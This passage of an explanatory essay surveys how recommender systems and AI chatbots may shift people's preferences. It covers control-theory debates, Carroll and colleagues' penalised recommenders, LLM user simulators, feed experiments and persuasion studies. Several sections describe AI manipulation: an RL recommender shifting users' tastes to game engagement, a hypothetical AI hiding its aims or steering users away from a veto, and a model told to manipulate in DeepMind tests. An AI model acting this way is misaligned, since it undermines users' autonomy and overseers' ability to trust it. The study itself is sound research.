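Another commenter objected to the claim that "wanting" has to be mysterious. In control theory, a system controls for something if it pushes an error towards zero. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 has an error of 3, and it heats the room until the error disappears. We can explain how the thermostat came to have that setting without denying that it controls the temperature. The commenter thought most of our ordinary concepts could survive if we rebuilt them this way.

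Byrnes agreed that such definitions exist and overlap with what we mean by wanting. He saw no point in arguing over whether they are what we meant all along. He mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended a version of free will in a 1984 book and wrote in a new preface in 2015 that perhaps he should have abandoned the term.

Control covers some cases of manipulation well. If someone secretly rewires a thermostat so that it reads 20 when the room is at 15, the thermostat fails to reach its target, much as Dora fails to get a good dinner. If someone turns the dial to 15, the thermostat works perfectly and keeps the room cold. The brainwashed man is like this second thermostat because he competently pursues the aims the group gave him. A good teacher may also change a student's aims, and we can't use control theory to decide who may change another person's aims.

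### Leaving it to human judgement

A third commenter accepted that there is no sharp line between manipulation and help, but thought that people could tell them apart well enough. Someone could tell an AI system not to do anything to them that they would consider manipulation, and to ask about borderline cases. The result might not be the future they would most want, but they would like it a lot. Carroll and colleagues are similarly hopeful because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing preferences.

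The labelling studies are only a mild objection to this, because the annotators who disagreed were judging strangers from a transcript. A person judging their own case knows more about it and doesn't need anyone else to agree.

Byrnes regards this approach as giving up on a definition. It also doesn't resolve his earlier worry, because a system that could gradually shift social norms could shift people's standards for manipulation too. He isn't sure this would happen, since a system that cared about those standards might notice the overall pattern and object to it.

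Wang and colleagues' study includes a small example of shifting judgement. After long sessions of labelling, students reported that they had become oversensitive to manipulation. Their standards became stricter without anyone trying to change them, but steady exposure to mild manipulation could presumably make people more tolerant.

Two commenters discussed the worry using the example of an AI system that likes pink ponies. The system honestly tells its user that it will keep describing futures in a way that makes ponies look appealing, and the user can forbid this. One commenter, who trusted human judgement, argued that if the user hears all this and still comes to want a future full of ponies, the user likes that future. The other replied that from outside the situation he could expect severe manipulation, even though he would not call it manipulation once he was in it. He added that the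 system might arrange for the user never to ask the question that would lead to a veto, or for someone else to ask it.

In a 2018 comment on Armstrong's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended questioning the system. If a user asks what the system is trying to achieve and the answer is that it aims to change the user's beliefs, the user can tell it to stop. If the answer conceals this aim, the system's other answers must be consistent with the lie, and further questions may expose it. Armstrong answered that true statements can also mislead. For example, the valet could truthfully say that he wants to help his employer write the best possible will.

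In the same discussion, Wei Dai raised a harder case in which the system hides nothing. It sincerely believes that the user should change a moral view and offers to explain the arguments on both sides. But it gives too much weight to some kinds of argument, and its efforts to be clear also make it very convincing. The user can question it for as long as he likes, receive only honest answers and still adopt a mistaken view. Small errors could add up to a large change in his values, and at each stage he would judge the system by values it had already helped to change.

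Christiano agreed that this could happen, but he didn't expect an AI system to remove the risk of moral error, which people also face when they think alone. He suggested that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work and weaker family ties may have changed people's values over the past few centuries more than AI will, without anyone endorsing the change. The comparison is fair but not entirely reassuring. Dai expected AI systems to have a much greater effect once they mediate most human conversation.

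One of Byrnes's commenters proposed using people's present trust in their future opinions as a check. The idea comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, which we can write as

P_now(A | P_later(A) = p) = p

If a woman learned that after a year of study she would be 90% sure of some claim, she should normally be 90% sure of it now. This would not hold if she expected to be drunk then, or if someone was going to spend the year undermining her grip on reality. The commenter calls a change of opinion legitimate if it respects this principle. By this test, the brainwashed man's conversion was illegitimate if, before joining, he would not have trusted the opinions the group was going to give him.

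The commenter admits that the principle supplies a term more than an explanation, since what makes a change trustworthy is still an open question. The principle also requires the person to know roughly how the change will happen, and people rarely foresee a slow shift in their own standards. Researchers could at least look for such shifts by asking people to label the same dialogues every few years. If fewer people called a dialogue manipulative each time, their standards would probably have changed, but the labels wouldn't show whether people had learned something or had only grown used to manipulation.

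## Estimating preference shifts from behaviour

Researchers who study preferences can record what someone watches, buys or says, but they have to infer what the person wants. Labels present the same difficulty, because they can show that people's standards have changed without showing why.

Clicks and reviews are a poor guide to preferences even when nobody is trying to influence anyone. *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a woman booking a hotel online. She picks from a list of ten before she has stayed in any of them, so her click records a guess about which she will like. In a later review, she may complain about the booking process or that the hotel wasn't what she expected, but these complaints reveal little about what she likes in a hotel.

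### Three explanations for the same clicks

To get from clicks to preferences we need a *choice model*, an assumed rule that links a person's hidden preferences to their choices. In the widely used *logit* model, people usually pick what they value most but sometimes pick something else. With two videos on offer, one about gardening and one about conspiracies, the probability of picking the conspiracies is

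P(conspiracies) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(v_G − v_C)))

Here v_G and v_C are the values of the two videos to the person, and β is how consistently the person picks the better one. If β is 0 they choose at random, and if it is very large they hardly ever pick the worse video.

Suppose the gardening man values the gardening video at 2 and the conspiracy video at 0, and his β is 1. He then picks the conspiracies 12% of the time. Some months later he picks them 27% of the time, which could have happened in at least three ways:

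- *His preferences changed.* He now values the conspiracy video at 1, so the gap between the videos is 1 instead of 2.
- *His beliefs changed.* He still values conspiracies at 0, but titles like "What your seed packets hide" have convinced him that half of these videos are really about gardening. He therefore expects a value of 0.5 × 2 = 1.
- *His choices became more random.* He now watches late at night when he is half asleep, so his β has fallen to 0.5. The gap is still 2, but β times the gap is 1.

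The probability is 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27 in every case, but only a change in his preferences would be a preference shift. The misleading titles look more like deception, and his being sleepy is not objectionable.

More data would help somewhat. Suppose he values cooking videos at 1, so that when he is alert he picks gardening over cooking 73% of the time. If only his taste for conspiracies has changed, this figure stays the same, but if his β has halved, it falls to 62%. However, it would also fall to 62% if all his tastes had become half as strong. The formula contains only β multiplied by the values, so no record of choices can distinguish weaker preferences from more careless choosing. Researchers therefore usually fix β in advance.

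### Preferences and irrationality

β represents only random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that if we allow for every possible kind of mistake, behaviour tells us nothing about preferences. They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour. An observer sees the person's policy, π, and tries to work out R. But

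for every π and every R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π

The proof is short because p can be the planner that produces π for every reward function. More observation doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

For example, we could explain why Janice cancelled her holiday in Brazil in any of these ways:

- She wanted to calm her parents more than she wanted the holiday, and she acted sensibly.
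- She wanted the holiday more, but guilt makes her act against her own wishes.
- She wanted above all to upset her parents, but she always does the opposite of what she wants.

On Noggle's account of pressure, our verdict on her father depends on whether she acted sensibly or against her wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the absurd idea that Janice always does the opposite of what she wants, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Reversing both her wishes and her way of acting on them adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. Other absurd explanations, such as that she wants nothing and merely behaves as she does, are probably simpler than the sensible ones, because a sensible explanation has to include her biases and their strengths. Armstrong and Mindermann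 argue that sensible explanations are more complex, but do not prove it.

They also suggest defining manipulation as pushing people into situations where they choose badly by their own reward function. This fits Dora, who wanted a good dinner and picked the worse restaurant. But we can apply the definition only after deciding what someone wants. If we assume that people want to do exactly what they do, they never choose badly, so by this definition nobody can manipulate them.

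People often agree about what other people want and when those people are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as a reasonable choice. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. A logit model with a fixed β is a crude normative assumption, and any estimate of a preference shift that uses it could be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

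### A recommender with simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict, before a new recommender was launched, how it would change users' preferences. Their method uses only records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people picked. They tested it on simulated users because nobody knows the true preferences of real users.

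Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, and so is each item's content. The value of an item is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact opposite. At each step the recommender offers a *slate*, which is a mixture of items, and the user picks one according to a version of the logit model:

P(x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^(β u·x)

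The user also has a hidden internal state, z_t, which consists of their preferences u_t and anything else that affects their later behaviour. The next state depends on the current state and the slate. The recommender sees only slates and choices, so the model is a type of *hidden Markov model*, in which we infer an unseen state from the observations it produces.

The rule for how preferences change comes from the theory of chosen preferences. Under this rule, users expect future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that such slates would satisfy. A recommender can therefore change what users like by changing what they expect to be available.

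Carroll and colleagues deliberately set up their study so that one shift in users' tastes would raise a recommender's score. Users start with tastes near 130°. They choose fairly randomly if their taste moves to 80°, where β is 1, and much more consistently if it moves to 270°, where β is 4. If a slate contained every direction equally, a user at 80° would pick items worth 0.45 on average, and a user at 270° would pick items worth 0.86. A recommender that adds up these values, which the study calls engagement, can therefore score more by moving users to 270°.

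The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each. They used 7,500 to train a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots, and kept 2,500 for testing. From a user's past slates and choices, the network produces a probability for each preference the user might now have. The choice model then converts these probabilities into a prediction of the next choice:

P(next choice) = Σ_u P(next choice | u, next slate) × P(u | history)

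The network learns to predict the recorded choices and never receives the true preferences. To forecast a new recommender's effect, the researchers have it pick a slate. They then draw a choice from the network's prediction, add the slate and the choice to the user's history, and repeat. Many such runs give an estimate of how preferences would develop.

On the test data, the estimated preferences were almost as accurate as estimates made with full knowledge of how the users change. This held even when the researchers gave the network somewhat wrong values of β, though larger errors made the results worse. They acknowledge that different preferences can lead to the same choices. They avoided this problem by requiring the network to describe preferences with a few bell-shaped curves around the circle, which suited these users. With real users, they could not have checked whether it was suitable.

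### A distance that can be negative

Carroll and colleagues also wanted to measure how far a recommender moves people's preferences from a baseline. Ideally, the baseline would be how preferences develop in someone who can see all the available content and choose freely. No such person exists, so they used a recommender that picks items at random and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts. These shifts are considerable in the simulation, where users drift towards 80° under the random recommender.

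They define the distance between the actual preferences and a "safe" course of preferences as

D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

Here x_t is the item the user picks at time t under the recommender we are evaluating, and u_t is the user's preferences at that time. The safe preferences, u_t^safe, are either the ones the user started with or the ones they would have had under the random recommender. D is therefore how much more value these items have under the user's actual preferences than under the safe ones.

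We can try this on the gardening man. Suppose his preferences for gardening and conspiracies are now (2, 7), but under a random feed they would have stayed at (8, 1). The distance depends on what he is watching:

| Video | Value by actual preferences | Value by safe preferences | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed plot (0.3, 0.7) | 5.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Half and half (0.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Pruning (1, 0) | 2 | 8 | −6 |

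His preferences are the same in every row, but the distance can be positive, zero or negative. A feed that had already made him a believer could get a negative distance by showing him pruning videos.

The distance isn't symmetric either. Suppose he watches the seed plot under the actual feed and would watch the pruning video under the random one. The distance from his actual preferences to the safe ones is 2.4. The distance from the safe preferences to his actual ones is calculated with the pruning video instead, and is 8 − 2 = 6. D is a better measure of whether someone would still value the same items if their preferences had not moved than of how far those preferences have moved.

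Carroll and colleagues use D to penalise a recommender for changing people. They subtract two distances from engagement, one measured from the initial preferences and one from the natural ones, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. After rearranging, the recommender maximises

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × (value by current preferences) + ν₁ × (value by initial preferences) + ν₂ × (value by natural preferences)

In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight (ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3), so the penalised recommender maximised the average of real-time reward, initial reward and natural shifts reward. These are three of the eight objectives that Carroll and others compared in 2024.

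This average protects Bob from the conspiracy feed. Showing him conspiracies on all three evenings scores 100 by his current preferences and −300 by each of the others, a total of −500, while leaving him alone scores 30 by each, a total of 90. But it doesn't protect Derek, the reluctant poet. Ten years of poetry score −80 by his current preferences and 100 by each of the others, so making him a poet beats leaving him alone by 120 points.

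### What the penalty did

Carroll and colleagues trained two kinds of recommender, each with and without the penalty. The *myopic* kind considers only the next choice. The other uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to get the highest total reward over many steps. The table shows the results when training and scoring both used the users' true dynamics.

| Items valued by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
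|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum, before rounding | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning produced the highest engagement, 7.49. But the same items scored about zero when judged by users' initial preferences, and below zero when judged by the preferences users would have had under the random recommender. The myopic recommender had a similar but weaker effect, so looking only one step ahead did not prevent it from changing users' preferences.

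With the penalty, the reinforcement learning recommender's items scored 6.21 under users' initial preferences and 4.57 under their natural ones. Engagement fell 30%, to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company might not. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live tests at YouTube in which one improvement to a reinforcement learning recommender raised watch time by 0.85%. The drop in a real system could be much smaller than 30%, though, because the simulation was designed so that changing users' preferences would raise engagement.

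The penalised recommender's distance from the initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. This distance would have been 0 if users' preferences had not moved. They did move, but the recommender offered items that suited their old preferences better than their new ones.

The penalised recommender also has by far the highest sum, but the researchers trained it to maximise that sum, so the result shows that the training worked, not that the remaining changes were good for anyone. The researchers' plots of users' preferences are better evidence, because they show the penalised recommender keeping people closer to their initial and natural preferences. The plots don't show whether people ought to stay close to those preferences.

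### When the dynamics have to be learned

With real users, nobody would know the true preference dynamics. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained recommenders on choices simulated by their network, then scored them using the true dynamics. Without the penalty, the reinforcement learning recommender scored 6.40 by current preferences, −1.24 by initial ones and −1.83 by natural ones. With the penalty, it scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. The total was almost as high as when it had trained on the true users.

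The network was much less accurate at measuring the harm a recommender had done. These are its estimates for the unpenalised recommender in the earlier table:

| Items valued by | True value | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 2.05 |

The true distance from the natural preferences is 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58, but the network's estimate is 5.58 − 2.05 = 3.53, less than half the true value.

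Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the estimates still ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones. That would help a company choose between two recommenders, but not decide whether either is acceptable. The estimated sums for the penalised recommenders were closer to the truth, though slightly too low. So the network's estimates were too favourable for the recommenders that changed people most, perhaps because those recommenders led users to situations that were rare in its training data.

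The training data were also unusually helpful. Half of the trajectories came from a recommender that offered an even mixture of all content 80% of the time, which is very close to the random baseline. A company whose past recommenders all pursued engagement would have much less evidence about what its users would have been like without those recommenders.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge most of the other limits. Real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, and a model might need far more data to capture this. The simulated users had to pick something from every slate, but real users can leave. Above all, real platforms may not reward changing users' preferences as this simulation did. According to the survey, the published work on YouTube's recommender does not establish that its gains came from changing what users want.

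Most earlier simulations assumed even more. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, wrote his own rules for how political content changes beliefs and rewarded some recommenders for polarising users. He says the work does not prove that such manipulation is happening or that present systems are capable of it. Carroll and colleagues had to assume only how people choose, and could learn preference shifts from data.

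### Checking a model against real choices

Researchers can at least test whether a learned model predicts real choices under a new policy. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) did this with a system that asks users which artists they like. After the company launched a new policy for choosing the questions, the researchers compared the model's predictions with the records of 500,000 users. The predictions were more accurate than the results of the pre-launch live experiment, which had too few participants to be precise.

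This is encouraging, but it tests only how well the model predicts choices. If the gardening man picks conspiracies 27% of the time, a model that predicts 27% passes, whether it attributes the change to his tastes, the titles or his sleepiness.

More recent models have the same limitation. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) takes users who like a certain category, changes their past five-star ratings to one star, and finds that the model's predicted engagement changes with the edited history. This shows that the model responds to evidence about preferences, but doesn't show that it can predict how a feed would change them. The paper describes the model as a useful stand-in for reward, not an oracle of human behaviour. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) estimates preferences from how often people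 chose something before, and leaves preferences that change over time to future research.

### Language models as users

Many researchers now use large language models to simulate users. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed 50 simulated users nothing but action and horror films. The users then rated 500 films picked at random. Those who had scrolled through more than 20 pages tended to give action and horror higher ratings, and very different genres lower ones. This resembles a known effect in people, who often come to like what they see repeatedly.

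Another possible explanation is that a language model treats 50 pages of horror films as evidence that the person it is playing was a horror fan all along. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls this *user drift*. In its example, two health coaches each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. If one coach uses technical language, the model may start to play a serious athlete. Any difference in how satisfied the two men are may then come from the model playing two different people.

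When a language model simulates the users, comparing a feed with a baseline can show an influence that doesn't exist. Suppose the model simulates men who like gardening and whose tastes can't change. If the feed shows conspiracy videos, the model simulates 40% of them as having already liked conspiracies, compared with 10% if the feed shows gardening. The total variation distance between the two simulated groups' tastes is 0.3, which looks like a large influence even though neither feed changed anyone's tastes.

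To detect user drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about traits the experiment could not have changed, such as their race. If the answers differ between the two conditions, the experiment is comparing different people. Giving each simulated user more details relevant to the experiment at the start reduces the problem, but irrelevant details sometimes make it worse.

Other simulators don't separate preferences from habits. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* that a setting meant to control only how long simulated users browse also affected what they chose. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), simulated users are instructed to choose consistently with their previous interactions. If they settle into narrow interests, that instruction may be partly responsible.

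Even without these problems, simulated users may not change their minds the way people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from an online forum where people invite others to challenge their views. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight language models playing the poster misjudged between 41% and 46% of the replies, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models gave less weight than people to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility, so a simulation could underestimate the effect of a guilt trip like the one Janice's father used.

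Simulated users also tend to be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulated users too cooperative and too positive in their feedback. A company that tested a feed on them might miss complaints that would reveal a problem. But simulators differ. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that real users who replied to a chatbot objected 20.5% of the time when it had challenged their position and 8.2% of the time when it had endorsed it. One simulator objected 27.1% of the time in both cases, while three others responded to the two cases much as real users did.

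Measuring drift in real users is difficult too. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, studied three months of records from 200 users of the video platform Kuaishou. They compared the categories of content each person engaged with on consecutive days, using a measure that runs from 0 (the same categories) to 1 (no categories in common). The average was 0.63 for the real users and 0.17 for an existing set of synthetic users. The synthetic set did not simulate the same people, so the comparison is rough. Few people's preferences can have changed that much overnight, so most of the 0.63 is probably ordinary variety, such as watching football on Saturday and a cookery programme on Sunday.

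## Measuring preference shifts in experiments on people

A man who watches football on Saturday and a cookery programme on Sunday would probably do so whichever feed he used. To separate this ordinary variety from a feed's influence, researchers can decide at random who uses the feed and compare those who used it with those who didn't.

### A control group as a baseline

Nobody can observe how interested in conspiracies the gardening man would have become without his feed, but an experiment can estimate the average for many people like him. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 such men and toss a coin for each one. The men who get heads use the feed for some months, and the men who get tails, the *control group*, do not. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be similar in other ways that affect their interest, such as how many men have a brother-in-law who talks about conspiracies.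 If the average interest in conspiracies is then 7 with the feed and 3 in the control group, the feed's estimated *average treatment effect* is 7 − 3 = 4 points.

The average difference between the groups doesn't show how the feed affected any particular man. It also depends on what the control group did instead. If those men used another company's feed, the experiment compares two feeds, and a difference of 0 could mean that both changed their users' preferences by the same amount. Like any departure from a baseline, the difference is evidence of influence but not of manipulation.

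Two randomly chosen groups will differ a little by luck, so researchers need a lot of people to detect a small effect. They usually state effects in *standard deviations*, which measure how widely people's answers vary. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations is one point. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size (80% *power*) and accept a 5% risk of announcing a shift when there is none. The number of people they need in each group is

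n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Since we divide by the square of the shift, halving the shift to 0.025 quadruples the number of people needed to about 25,000 per group. Researchers need fewer people if they ask the same questions before the experiment, because people's earlier answers predict much of their later ones. If the correlation between the earlier and later answers is 0.9, they need only 1 − 0.9² = 19% as many, or about 1,200 per group for the original shift of 0.05.

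An average shift of one point may or may not be trivial. It could mean that everyone moved by one point, or that one person in twenty moved by 20 points and nobody else moved.

### The Facebook experiments

Sunstein begins his book on manipulation with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Some users saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. The first group then wrote fewer positive posts, and the second wrote fewer negative ones. The data scientists concluded that emotions spread through social networks, and many people were alarmed that a platform could make its users sadder or angrier.

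With two groups of 300,000 people, researchers can detect a shift of 0.007 standard deviations, which no user would notice. The experiment measured people's use of certain words and didn't measure what they wanted. Someone who sees fewer cheerful posts may feel less cheerful, but they also have fewer cheerful posts to reply to, so a change in their words may reflect either or both.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran longer tests of political attitudes on Facebook and Instagram. In separate experiments, they ordered posts chronologically, reduced reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources, and removed political advertisements. According to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), feed ranking and resharing strongly shaped what political content people saw and engaged with,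 but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

The participants had been using these platforms before the experiments began, so the experiments tested the effect of removing a feature of the feed after years of exposure to it. The results therefore don't show that feeds have no effect on people's politics.

### Switching an algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which added other accounts and reordered the posts. The researchers paid American users to stay on one of the two, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Roughly a quarter had been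 using the chronological feed beforehand, and the rest had been using the algorithmic one. The random assignment either kept people on their existing feed or moved them to the other.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
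| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people towards conservative positions, but switching it off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. Users kept following these accounts after the algorithm was switched off, so the accounts' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds.

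This result matters for the choice between baselines. An experiment that switches a feed off shows what would happen if the feed did nothing *from now on*. To find out what the person would have been like if the feed had *never* done anything, we need people who haven't used it yet. The two baselines would give the same answer if people recovered as quickly as Bob does in the model, but these users did not.

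The evidence for the asymmetry is only moderately strong. About 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, and by the formula above, two groups of 600 give 80% power only for shifts of 0.16 standard deviations or more. An index of all the political attitudes moved by 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, significant results tend to be overestimates, so the true shift may well be smaller. The switching-off groups were larger, but a shift of 0.05 could still have gone undetected. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who hadn't, although the accounts they followed support the researchers' explanation.

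Gauthier and colleagues measured attitudes and actions, and found no significant effect on which party people identified with or on *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may change within weeks while political identities take much longer. If so, a seven-week experiment is best at detecting changes in opinion, which matter least to a theory of preference shift. We also can't tell from the results whether a user who changed their mind had read a good argument or a misleading one.

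### Six months of other rankings

Other researchers have changed feeds without a platform's help by using a browser extension that rearranges posts before the user sees them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this on 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. A control group of 2,729 saw each platform's usual ranking, and the rest saw one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate or curious posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from 95 sources of varied politics.

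Taken together, the five alternative rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards each party shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A simple comparison would need about 21,500 people per group to detect such a small shift reliably. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they had people's earlier answers and pooled the five rankings. The result only just passed the 5% significance threshold, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of the ten had changed, we would expect about one false positive in every two such studies. But three of the ten were significant here, and Piccardi and co-authors had found a similar fall of 2.1 points after ten days on X, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

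The other two significant outcomes were time spent on the platforms and the quality of people's experiences there. Participants spent 0.32 minutes more per day on X but less time on Facebook and Reddit, and they reported slightly worse experiences overall. This is another reason not to treat time on a platform as a measure of what people want.

Stray and colleagues set out to change how participants felt about their opponents, and participants didn't know which ranking they had. Under a definition based on intent and covertness, this would come close to counting as manipulation, but under one based on consent it might not, since everyone had agreed to join a study. The researchers acknowledge that such designs raise serious ethical and political questions. Measuring the shift isn't enough to answer those questions, because a company that secretly made people warmer towards their opponents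 by showing them fabricated stories could produce the same 0.027 shift.

### Persuasion in conversation

In conversations, researchers can examine what the influencer says as well as its effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. The control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. Comparison with such an *active control* removes from the measured shift any effect of merely having a conversation or answering the same questions twice.

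The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had been paid to prepare. Compared with the control conversation, they shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. A fourth experiment measured donations instead of attitudes. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

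The AI systems seem to have outperformed the debaters by writing more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and they did no better than debaters who had received further coaching. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted the size of the effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

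This is only partial evidence about manipulation. We might expect people who respond well to evidence to be moved more by true claims than by false ones, but a reasonable person who can't check a claim during a chat may believe it because most things people say are true. The persuaders also argued for only one side, as Dora's acquaintance did with his reviews, so even a conversation with no false claims could have moved someone further from what they would think if they knew everything relevant. The experiments could not detect this because they did not compare people's views with their fully informed views, as Tarsney's definition requires.

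### Asking a system to manipulate

Researchers at Google DeepMind came closer to testing manipulation itself. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, they ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in which an AI model tried to change participants' views about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They gave one version of the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative techniques, and gave another the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. This comparison holds the aim fixed and varies the method, as a definition based on how the change comes about would require.

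An AI judge looked for eight techniques in the conversations about policy, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the responses from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the other version. But the extra techniques often made no detectable difference to what participants believed or did. The two versions were about equally effective on public policy, while the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing views about investments and at reversing their views about supplements.

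People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged a group. But the experiment randomized only the instructions, not the use of each technique. The model may have appealed to guilt mostly when people were already resisting it, which could make these appeals look ineffective even if they worked.

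The control group read cards that also argued for one side, so the comparison shows how much more effective the model was than one-sided cards. In the health experiment, the cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. The version of the model told not to deceive was *less* likely than these cards to strengthen people's views. If the cards had been less persuasive, the same answers from the model would have looked more influential.

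These experiments measured beliefs, stated preferences and actions. For example, participants rated which of two supplements they preferred and could give up part of a bonus for a short trial of one. But the supplements were fictitious, and someone who switches after hearing about side effects has probably changed a belief rather than what they want from a supplement. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it may include the effects of honest persuasion. Counting manipulative techniques doesn't fully separate manipulation from honest persuasion either. Janice's father appeals to guilt over both the holiday and the embezzled money, and a judge that looks for appeals to guilt would count both.

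### Weeks with a chatbot

A single conversation can't show how daily chatbot use affects someone. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a randomised trial that tracked people's loneliness, time with others, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it from week to week. Emotional dependence and problematic use are closer than a policy opinion to the worry about the conspiracy feed, because they concern how much someone comes to want the product.

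The trial compared ways of using a chatbot. In the weekly results, neutral and engaging voices had no clear effect on any of the four outcomes, nor did personal and non-personal conversation topics. People who used the chatbot for longer each day became slightly lonelier and more dependent, and spent a little less time with others, even after accounting for their answers the week before. But people chose how long to spend, so the link with time isn't experimental evidence. For example, a man whose friends have just moved away may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more because of the move.

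Loneliness also fell slightly from week to week during the trial. We can't attribute this to the chatbot, because the trial compared different ways of using it and had no group that didn't use it. The trial also didn't test whether people who became dependent had been manipulated. Someone can come to depend on a chatbot because it flatters them, or because it is available when nobody else is.

### Audits of real conversations

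Experimenters pay people to take part and usually choose the subject for them, while an audit examines what people do of their own accord. For *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with its Claude models from one week in December 2025. The company looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against their own values, and separately for signs that this had happened.

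Severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality was rare, occurring in an estimated one in 1,300 conversations, or about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Around one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The problems were concentrated in certain subjects, while software development, about 40% of use, carried little risk. Distortion that had visibly taken place was rarer still.

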